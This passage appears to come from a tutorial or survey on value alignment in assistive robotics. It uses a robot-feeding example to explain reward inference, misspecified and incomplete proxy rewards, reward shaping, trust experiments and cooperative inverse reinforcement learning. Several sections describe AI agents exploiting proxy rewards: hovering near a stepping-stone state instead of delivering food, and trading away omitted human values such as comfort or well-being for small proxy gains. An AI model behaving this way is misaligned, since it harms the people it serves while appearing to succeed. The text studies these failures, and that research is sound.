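Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) = α · log(π_w(a | s) / π_w(a* | s)).

The behaviour does not determine the reward for a*. The proof sets that reward to b(s), where b can be any function of the state, and derives the remaining rewards. Each choice of b gives a different reward function that explains the same behaviour.

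Suppose the person in the meal example holds back from a fast spoon 90% of the time and leans in to a gentle one 90% of the time, and α is 1. Each usual response must then be worth log 9, or about 2.2 points, more than the alternative to the same spoon. But b(fast) and b(gentle) can be any two numbers, so the behaviour fits a person who far prefers gentle delivery and one who far prefers fast delivery equally well. The robot needs to know which delivery the person prefers. This ambiguity is not a problem for Yu and colleagues, because they want varied simulated partners and do not need to find out what any particular person likes.

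### Preferences and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the person acts well on their own preferences, at least most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, for example one that produces π whatever the reward is.

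Consider a person who always holds back from a fast spoon and leans in to a gentle one. Three odd explanations fit perfectly:

- The person has no preferences (R is zero everywhere) and acts from habit.
- The person gets 1 point for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward and always picks the action with the lowest.

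More observation cannot rule out the other possible rewards, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the human's entire policy. The robot's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the robot does, some reward remains possible under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running a planner on its reward gives back the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three odd explanations add only a few operations to the policy. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it also has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security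 numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and program length depends on the choice of programming language. Even without the conjecture, if a planner p and a reward function R explain a policy, then so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The two explanations are about equally long, so a robot that prefers simpler explanations cannot distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

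Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about people, together with enough data, will be sufficient to learn what a person prefers. In the feeding task, we can assume that the person usually picks the better option, that their reward is the task reward plus weighted penalties, and that nobody enjoys spills or excess force. These assumptions rule out all three odd explanations. Holding back then means that w_spill is above 8, and more varied meals can narrow down the other weights.

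Designers of assistive robots make assumptions like these anyway, so the theorem is less of a barrier than it first appears. The practical danger is that an assumption is false for a particular person. Someone with a weak neck may hold back because leaning in is difficult. If the robot assumes the person is free to choose whether to lean in, it will become more certain after every meal that the person hates spills.

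### People misjudge what the robot will do

Instead of inferring the reward, the designer could ask the person to write it down, but what the person writes depends on how they think the robot will respond. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example with two switches. One takes the robot to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the robot can do nothing afterwards. The person wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so any reward that looks right to them makes the robot press the wrong one.

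They write D^H for the human's beliefs about the robot's abilities and their effects, and D^R for the robot's actual abilities and effects. The human's expectations are limits on how often the robot visits certain states, such as "never the unsafe state". A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the human thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations in D^H. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for the robot violates an expectation in D^R. They show in Theorem 1 that in some cases every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

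The switch example proves the theorem, but only because of how it defines rewards. Each reward depends on a state and an action, and the robot cannot act in the two end states, so the supervisor can reward the robot only for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward it for reaching the safe state, the robot would use its own correct knowledge of the switches, and one reward would work in both D^H and D^R.

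Probably more often, a correct reward exists but the person has no reason to write it. A user who believes that the arm always slows down near a face will not think to penalize speed. *Goal Alignment*, an earlier paper by Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), gives a household example in which a user asks for tea, expecting good leaves, and the robot uses the nearest ones, which are stale and from the bottom of a cupboard. Asking "is that all you need?" would not reliably have helped, because people leave out requirements they cannot imagine being violated, such as that tea should contain water.

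In the model, the mismatch concerns the transition function T, which the Dec-POMDP and the POSG treat as common knowledge. More statements about the reward help little if the same false belief shapes all of them, but information about the belief itself does help. In the tea example, the user also provides a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but the robot cannot climb ladders. If the robot knows what the user believes about it, it can work out what the user expected the plan to achieve and look for another way to achieve the same result.

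### People may not know their own preferences yet

The human may not know their own preferences either, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. Someone who has never eaten with a robot's help may not know whether they prefer the spoon from the front or the side. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) models this as a Dec-POMDP in which neither agent knows the parameters of their shared reward, but the human observes each reward as it arrives. The parameters are now missing from O_H as well as O_R, and the robot has to track what the human has learned.

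In Chan's example, a person drinks either tea or coffee every morning. One drink is worth 1 point and the other 0, but the person does not know which, and they lose 0.1 points whenever they make the drink themselves. If they knew their taste, the robot should wait a day, see which drink they make, and serve it from then on. But this person's first choice is random, so a robot that keeps serving it gets them an average of 0.5 points a day, less than the 0.9 they would get if the robot never did anything. The best robot serves one of the drinks on the first day so that the person can taste it, lets them choose on the second, and serves that choice afterwards, which earns them 1 point a day from the third day on.

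*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the example and proves theorems about it. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. In each round the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and only the human sees the reward. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

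If the human already knows the arms and suggests the best one most often, the robot can pull the most frequent suggestion, and its expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that the same robot can fail permanently if the human is still learning and always suggests the arm that has looked best so far. With some probability, the human and robot settle on a worse arm, the human never gets the experience that would change their mind, and the loss continues in every round. The robot can avoid this by trying each arm repeatedly, at a rate that falls towards zero, so that the human gets enough data to learn which arm is best.

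People who learn badly can still be easy to help. A "win-stay, lose-shift" player repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0. Alone, this player never stops choosing bad arms. But each arm the player suggests reveals whether the last reward was 1 or 0, so a robot that knows the rule can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

Chan and colleagues tested these results on simulated humans, with four arms and 50 rounds. A robot trained to help the win-stay, lose-shift player reduced the pair's average regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. With four of the five kinds of learner, robots that assumed the human already knew the arms did worse than no robot. For a learner who usually picks the arm with the best average so far, a robot with the correct model raised the reward by 2.1 points, and one with that false assumption lowered it by almost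 4. The robot trained for this learner also helped the three other kinds that had room to improve, so the model of learning did not always have to be exact.

None of these experiments involved real people. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still agrees with the paper's core idea that people often discover their preferences only through experience, and that a robot that ignores this can prevent the discovery. Chan also thinks that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that a small test with human data would have been more valuable than most of the other theorems. In simulation, the robots had access to the human's learning rule, but it is unclear how a designer would obtain such a rule for a real person.

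## What the human loses when the robot's reward is incomplete

In the feeding example, the careful user lost 11 points because of the incomplete reward, while the undemanding user lost none with the same reward. In general, we can measure this loss by comparing the return the person gets with the best return the robot could have given them.

### A measure of the loss

Suppose the person follows a policy π_H and the robot follows π_R. Since r_H = r_task + r_pref, the human's return J_H is the sum of a task return J_task and a preference return J_pref. The loss is

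Loss(π_R) = max_π J_H(π_H, π) − J_H(π_H, π_R).

Both terms use the same policy for the person, so the loss measures only how much better the robot could have done. The person may still react to the robot. For example, someone who holds back when the spoon moves fast and leans in when it moves gently is following a single policy.

Now let π* be the robot policy that is best for the human, and let π_R be optimal for r_task. Leaving π_H out of the notation,

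Loss(π_R) = [J_task(π*) − J_task(π_R)] + [J_pref(π*) − J_pref(π_R)]

≤ J_pref(π*) − J_pref(π_R).

The second line follows because π_R maximizes task reward, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The human loses at most the difference in preference return between the two policies.

For a careful user who always leans in, fast delivery has a task return of 100 and a preference return of −13 (10 points for the spilled particle and 3 for the excess force). Gentle delivery has a task return of 98 and a preference return of 0. The bound is therefore 13, and the actual loss is 11. They differ by 2 because gentle delivery earns 2 points less task reward.

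The preference reward in these examples is never positive, so the loss also cannot exceed the total penalty that the robot's policy incurs. A designer who knows the person's weights could estimate this upper bound from trial meals without finding the best policy. Trained robots are rarely exactly optimal, and if the robot's task return is δ below the best possible, the bound rises by δ.

The bound can fail once the user adapts to the robot. In the earlier game where both choose at the same time, the robot is fast and the careful user holds back and gets 89 points, against 98 if both agents had the user's reward. Only 3 of the 9 points lost are preference return, and the other 6 are task reward. The first bracket is now positive because the user behaves differently with each of the two robots.

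### When the difference is harmless

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use nearly the same measure for a single agent. They call a robot's policy ε-value aligned if the human's return from it is within ε of the best possible return from every state, and exactly aligned if ε is zero. Let OPT(r) be the set of policies that are optimal for a reward r. A robot that acts optimally on r_R is exactly aligned with the human if

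OPT(r_R) ⊆ OPT(r_H),

so that every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. We can apply this to feeding as long as the person's policy is fixed, because the person is then part of the robot's environment.

The human can lose reward even if the two rewards share an optimal policy. If fast and gentle delivery both earned a task reward of 98, the robot might choose either, but only gentle delivery would be best for the careful user.

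Fast delivery is best for two of the five users, the one with the default weights and the undemanding one, so the condition holds for them. But this depends on the environment. If fast delivery spilled two particles instead of one, the default user would get 97.7 points from it and 98 from gentle delivery, so the same robot with the same reward would harm that user.

Brown and colleagues want to give robots a driver's test, a short set of questions that verifies alignment. They prove such a test exists if the robot optimizes a weighted sum of the same features as the human's reward and the tester can ask about the robot's weights or which trajectories it prefers. A tester who can ask only which actions the robot would take cannot verify exact alignment.

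### Shaping rewards

Some differences are harmless in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified them for Markov decision processes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They allow the designer to add a term of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Designers use such terms, known as potential-based shaping, to speed up learning. If Φ is higher when the spoon is closer to the mouth, the robot earns reward for approaching and pays it back for retreating.

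Over an episode of N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the shaping terms add up to

γ^N Φ(s^N) − Φ(s^0).

The robot influences the final state s^N but not the starting state s^0. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that shaping can therefore change the best policy when the horizon is finite. In a meal of 200 steps, a robot that ended with the spoon at the person's face would get a higher total reward than one that had withdrawn it. Setting the potential to zero at the end solves this problem, because the total reward of every episode from the same starting state then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s^0), whatever the agents observe or do.

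*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the result to several agents who have separate rewards and observe the full state. Adding a separate shaping term to each agent's reward, with zero potential in terminal states, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. So if r_H and r_R differed only by such a term, the human and the robot would have the same equilibria as a team that shared r_task. Both papers also prove a converse, that any other kind of added term changes the solution in some environments. It may still be harmless in a particular environment, as it is for the undemanding user.

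Penalties for force and spills lower the careful user's return by 13 points in a fast meal and by nothing in a gentle one. A shaping term would change both returns by the same amount, so these penalties are not shaping terms. Without discounting, shaping rewards must add up to zero around any loop of states (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). A robot that presses too hard and then returns to its earlier position completes a loop with a negative total, so the force penalty fails this test.

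The spill penalty passes this test because spilled food never returns to the spoon, so there is no loop to check. We can write the penalty as a change in potential, with Φ = −w_spill · n, where n is the number of particles spilled so far. But this potential is not zero at the end of the meal. To make the penalty a proper shaping term, the last step would have to add back the penalty for every spilled particle, and the total reward would no longer penalize spills.

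### Pushing an incomplete reward to its limit

The robot can do only limited damage when it has just two ways to deliver food. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a robot that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective. They describe the world by L attributes that the human values. The human's utility U and a constraint function C both increase with each attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so once C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

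The robot's objective, called the proxy, depends on J of the L attributes, with J < L, and increases with each of those J. The robot changes the state continuously until the proxy is as high as possible. The human chooses the proxy but cannot change the world directly.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value in that state (Theorem 1). Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This outcome need not be bad for the human, because the lowest values may be tolerable.

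Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to u or lower, however low u is. This happens if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, the second condition means that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.

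The proof starts with the states that give the human at least u. These states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute to raise the proxy further, so the proxy is highest outside the set, where utility is below u. The theorem also has a converse. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimize fully while the human's utility keeps returning to at least u.

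Diminishing returns can make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i), the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. Their Proposition 1 requires that an attribute's sensitivity tends to zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. It also requires that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that ∂C/∂s_i stays above some positive number.

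The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose all four stay at zero or above and start at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the proxy is revenue plus quality. The table shows what happens as a robot raises these two equally and lowers the other two equally.

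| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The human's utility rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are equal. The robot continues past this point, and in the last stage it raises the proxy by only 0.14 but removes 2 points of diversity and well-being.

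Whether the human ends up worse off than before depends on the starting point. From (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10, the same robot would also end at 14.1, which is a gain of 4.1. Compared with the best state, the human loses 5.9 in both cases. Utility cannot become arbitrarily low here because no attribute can fall below zero. (The square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so the constraint would not fit the model below zero.)

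Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. In one, the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Any increase in the proxy then benefits the human, but the robot may be unable to increase it. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and quality can add up to at most 2, and they already total 2 at the start.

The other remedy lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this is useless, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the human's only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. But if the robot does not waste resources and moves slowly enough for the human to keep up, the human can put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and change it before trading away the omitted ones becomes harmful.

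Together, the two remedies can reach the best state. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the others stay fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading diversity for revenue leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trading well-being for quality leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). But this requires the human to know the sensitivities and the robot to know which attributes to leave unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

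### Do the conditions hold for a feeding robot?

Suppose the proxy includes the food eaten and the speed of the meal, but omits clean clothes and freedom from force. The meal meets Theorem 2's compactness condition because every quantity in its 20 seconds is bounded. But the theorem also needs an omitted attribute that can fall low enough, and here the spoon's capacity and the arm's strength limit how far either one can fall.

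A limited loss can still be large. Suppose the spoon holds 10 particles and the arm can apply at most 5 newtons of excess force at each of the 200 steps, for a total of 1,000. Ignoring off-target force, the careful user loses 10 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600 points in the worst possible meal. The user who dislikes force loses 10 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,010 points, about 50 times the task reward of a fast meal.

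A robot rewarded for the task is unlikely to come near these figures, because the model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy, which is not true of feeding. Spilled food does not reach the mouth, so spilling usually lowers the task reward, and pressing harder on the lips does not necessarily deliver more food. The robot gives up the person's comfort only where this increases the task reward, which in the example means one spill and six units of force. The person may also be able to move, unlike the human in the model.

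The theorem is more relevant to stronger robots and longer tasks because both allow the omitted attributes to fall further. For example, a robot that lifts a person out of bed could injure them badly to save a few seconds.

### Rewarding the steps instead of the goal

A reward can also include something it should not. Assistive Gym's task reward rises as the spoon nears the mouth, but a nearby spoon is worth little to the person if they don't get any food. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight error of this kind can lead to the worst possible result.

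The example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to move from there succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. Moving again takes it to the goal, which has a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves earns 0.97 per step on average, the best possible. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, always moving earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent then stays there forever, and the human gets −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

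The theorems concern a proxy reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V*, which measures how much reward a state leads to later. Up to scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

Theorem 1 shows that however small β is, the agent in this example ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Theorem 2 gives one way such a reward could arise. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps by considering both the immediate reward and the value of the state each step leads to. If a learning algorithm assumes they consider only the reward, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data it learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. By Theorem 3, this learned reward leads to the worst result in the example whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

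The results about the worst outcome apply only to this three-state example, with reward averaged over unlimited time. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when an agent cannot often visit highly rewarded states but can easily return to a valuable stepping stone that has little reward of its own. They point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

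In feeding, the robot can be rewarded only once for each piece of food that reaches the mouth, but it can be rewarded at every step for holding the spoon nearby. An Assistive Gym episode lasts 200 steps whether or not the person has eaten, so delivering the food does not end the nearness reward. If the episode ended with the last bite, a large enough nearness reward would let the robot earn more by hovering than by feeding. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it rewards the robot for moving closer but not for staying there.

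### How much information a safe reward needs

A designer could try to fix each omission as they find it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on the information this could take for a very capable agent. The result assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximizes a proxy reward r̂. It also assumes that both r̂ and the true reward r* depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

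A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V†, which lies between the values of two cases. In the first, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and do no further harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot pursuing a random reward might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V†, q) / p

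bits of information about the true reward. Here, q is the average true reward from competently pursuing the best reward chosen without information, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. For each outcome, we can ask how likely a capable agent would be to achieve it if it tried, averaged over environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. The designer needs at least 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million, but fewer than 5 bits may be enough to satisfy the bound if p is one half.

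The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Theorem 2 allows known groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Marklund and colleagues argue that this relaxation would not help much with a coding agent that manages an energy grid.

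The feeding model does not fit these assumptions. A user who dislikes 12 newtons of force will dislike 15 newtons more, and three weights describe how a user ranks all possible meals that earn the same task reward. The theorem gives no reason to think that a designer needs millions of bits to describe someone's preferences about being fed.

Limiting how hard the agent optimizes the proxy is another way to avoid catastrophe. By Theorem 3, however little information the proxy contains, some proxy and some limit let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy. The limit keeps the agent's policy close to the uninformed ones, and the theorem requires that some of these equally promising policies turn out better than others. The recommender system shows a similar pattern, since the human's utility peaks before the proxy does. But the theorem does not specify where to set the limit.

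### Experiments on trust and performance

Qin and colleagues use simulated users to measure the loss from misalignment, and a University of Michigan group has studied it with people. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) gives the human and the robot separate reward functions and treats neither as the true one. A person's values may not be the best ones for a task. For example, a rehabilitation robot has to weigh a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term health.

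The participant plays a video game in which a soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each search, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and a second robot recommends whether to send in an armored robot for protection. Protection takes about 15 seconds. Meeting a threat without it costs 5 points of health. The participant makes the final decision. Each agent's reward is

R = −w_health · (health lost) − w_time · (time lost),

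and the two agents may have different weights.

The experiments compare three versions of the robot that gives the recommendations:

- The non-learner assumes that the participant has the same weights as the robot.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the participant's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but still maximizes its own reward.
- The adaptive learner estimates the participant's weights and adopts them as its own.

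The learners infer the weights from which recommendations the participant accepts or rejects. They assume the participant accepts a recommendation with a probability equal to the participant's trust in the robot, and otherwise tends to choose the action with the higher expected reward for the participant. Each participant played with all three versions, in a balanced order, and rated their trust after every site.

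*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has the largest set of results. In one experiment, with 24 students, the robot started with no information about people's weights. In the other, with 30 students, it started with a good estimate based on earlier players. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Starting estimate | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
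|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | none | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| | good | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | none | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| | good | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | none | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| | good | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | none | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| | good | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
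| Performance | none | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| | good | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

Without a starting estimate, the adaptive learner scored significantly better than both other robots on trust, acceptance and intention to rely on it. Participants also reported less frustration with it. The non-adaptive learner gained little from its estimates, with an average trust of 0.45 against 0.42 for the non-learner. This fits the earlier distinction between having information about a person's preferences and being rewarded for satisfying them.

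Performance did not differ significantly. It combines the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the participant's stated preferences, so it is the closest of the five measures to the human's return. Participants rejected about 12 of the non-learner's 40 recommendations and usually had enough information to make a good choice themselves. They therefore put in more effort and trusted the misaligned robot less, but the misalignment had no detectable effect on the result. With only 24 people and widely spread scores, a difference of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

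When the robot's starting estimate already suited most people, adapting it to each person brought no measurable benefit in this game. Trust, acceptance, workload and performance did not differ significantly between the adaptive learner and the non-learner, and participants intended to rely on the adaptive learner less. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

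In the earlier study by Bhat and colleagues, the 12 participants also trusted the adaptive learner most. Their average trust over the mission was significantly higher for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner, but the difference from the non-adaptive learner was not significant. Data collection was still under way, so these 12 may be among the 24 participants in the later study. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the same figures for 24 people as the table, so its user study is not independent evidence.

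Their chapter adds simulations in which misalignment reduced trust much more when threats were common. The penalties they chose help explain why. Losing health and losing time each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting. A robot that weights both at 0.5 loses 5 points if the person uses protection, and an expected 5 times the probability of a threat if the person goes without it. Leaving aside any effect on future trust, this robot never has a reason to recommend protection. A person with a health weight below 0.5 would not choose protection either, so the difference in rewards does no harm. In the simulations, such people trusted this robot as much as one that adapted to them.

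For someone with a health weight of 0.7, protection loses 3 points and going without it loses an average of 7 points times the probability of a threat, so this person wants protection whenever that probability is above 43%. The drone usually reports a probability near 90% at sites with a threat and near 10% elsewhere. The person and the robot therefore disagree at about three sites in ten when threats are rare and about seven in ten when they are common.

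However, trust is an imperfect sign of alignment. When the simulated human and robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their reward weights matched. The robot chose what was best on average, but the human judged each recommendation by its outcome, so protection at an empty site seemed to waste time.

The participants in the user studies were all students, and they could overrule the robot at every site. A person who is fed by a robot and cannot pull away or stop the arm can't compensate for its choices this way, so the robot's incomplete reward could reduce their comfort as well as their trust.

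## Sharing the human's reward while its content stays hidden

A designer can make a robot's reward depend on a person's preferences without knowing what those preferences are. In an assistance game, the robot and the person receive the same reward, r_R = r_H, but only the person knows its parameters. This removes the mismatch in rewards found in Qin and colleagues' basic case, but not the robot's lack of information.

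Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard form, known as CIRL, as a tuple:

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P_0, γ⟩

The states, actions, transition function and discount factor are the same as in a Dec-POMDP. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward if the parameters are θ, and P_0 is the joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both are drawn at the start, and θ then stays fixed. At each step, both agents see the state, choose their actions, see each other's action and earn the same reward. The human's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on the states and actions so far. It can't depend on the rewards, because they would reveal θ.

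In feeding, θ is the set of preference weights w, and R is r_task + r_pref. In CIRL, both agents see the full state, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption and studies assistants whose actions leave the human with less information about the state.

In CIRL, the robot's goal is always to maximize the person's reward, and learning about θ helps it do so. If it instead inferred that someone wanted coffee and adopted that desire, it would want coffee for itself. The designer doesn't need to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because both the person and the robot get more reward when the robot knows θ.

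### Acting on a belief about the user

Take the careful and undemanding users from the earlier example, and let p be the robot's probability that it is feeding the careful one. Gentle delivery is worth 98 to either user. Fast delivery is worth 87 to the careful user and 99.87 to the undemanding one, so its expected value is

87p + 99.87(1 − p) = 99.87 − 12.87p.

Gentle delivery is better once p exceeds 1.87/12.87, or about 0.145. The threshold is low because wrongly choosing fast delivery loses 11 points, while wrongly choosing gentle delivery loses only 1.87.

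At p = 0.5 the robot should therefore be gentle, which earns a reward of 98. If it could learn the user's type first, it would earn 98 half the time and 99.87 the other half. That averages about 98.94, so learning the type is worth about 0.94 points.

Suppose the robot can get some of this information by moving an empty spoon quickly towards the user and stopping short. A careful user leans back with probability 0.8 and an undemanding user with probability 0.1. The robot observes whether the user leans back and updates its belief using Bayes' rule.

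| What the person has done | p | Better delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | gentle |
| Leaned back once | 0.89 | gentle |
| Stayed still once | 0.18 | gentle |
| Stayed still twice | 0.05 | fast |

Whatever the user does on the first approach, the robot's best choice is still gentle delivery, so a robot that planned only one approach ahead would conclude that watching the user is worthless and never start. Planning several steps ahead shows that watching two approaches is worth about 0.54 points, before subtracting the time they take. With probability 0.405, the user is undemanding and stays still twice, and switching to fast delivery gains 1.87 points. With probability 0.02, the user is careful but happens to stay still twice, and switching loses 11 points.

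A robot that makes this calculation and knows the user cannot pull back learns nothing when they stay still, so p remains at 0.5 and it feeds them gently. The robot with only a task reward chose fast delivery for the same user, even when it knew their preferences.

### Reducing two agents to one planner

A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP, so it could be as hard as the tiling problem used in the NEXP-completeness proof. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it is easier because θ is the only private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees the state and both agents' actions, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human, who knows θ, takes the action listed for it, and the coordinator uses that action to update its belief about θ.

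The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states (Theorem 1). In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's private history, which grows with every step. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. So a feeding robot could discard its records of all past meals as long as it kept p.

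The remaining difficulty is the number of decision rules. The coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| actions. With two movements for the person, two kinds of delivery and five possible users, that is 2^5 × 2 = 64 actions. If each of three weights could take ten values, there would be 1,000 possible users and 2^1,001 actions.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this number to |A_R|, which is two in the feeding example. Their method plans backwards from the last step. Let σ be a robot plan that takes action a_R now and continues with plan v(a_H) after the human does a_H. If s now stands for the world's state together with θ, the value of the plan is

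α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′).

The planner has already computed the values on the right by this step. Because the human knows θ, the planner can find the human's best action for each θ directly instead of trying every decision rule. The resulting policy is still optimal.

In a cooking task where the robot does not know which recipe the person wants, the standard method took 394.5 seconds with two ingredients and three possible recipes, while the new method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe version in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

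The same change lets the planner allow for human mistakes by averaging over the human's possible actions instead of assuming the human takes the best one. The probabilities can depend on the actions' values in any way, but the human must still account for the robot's future behaviour when judging those values.

### Why people should not act as if alone

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as they would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such behavior can be a poor way to help a robot learn (Theorem 3). In their example, a robot watches a person make two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform belief about θ between 0 and 1.

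Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each item instead, they earn 1, and the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items and gains them 4.1 on the robot's.

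More generally, someone who prefers staples does better by making one of each if 1 + 50 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. The same argument for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92. A person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

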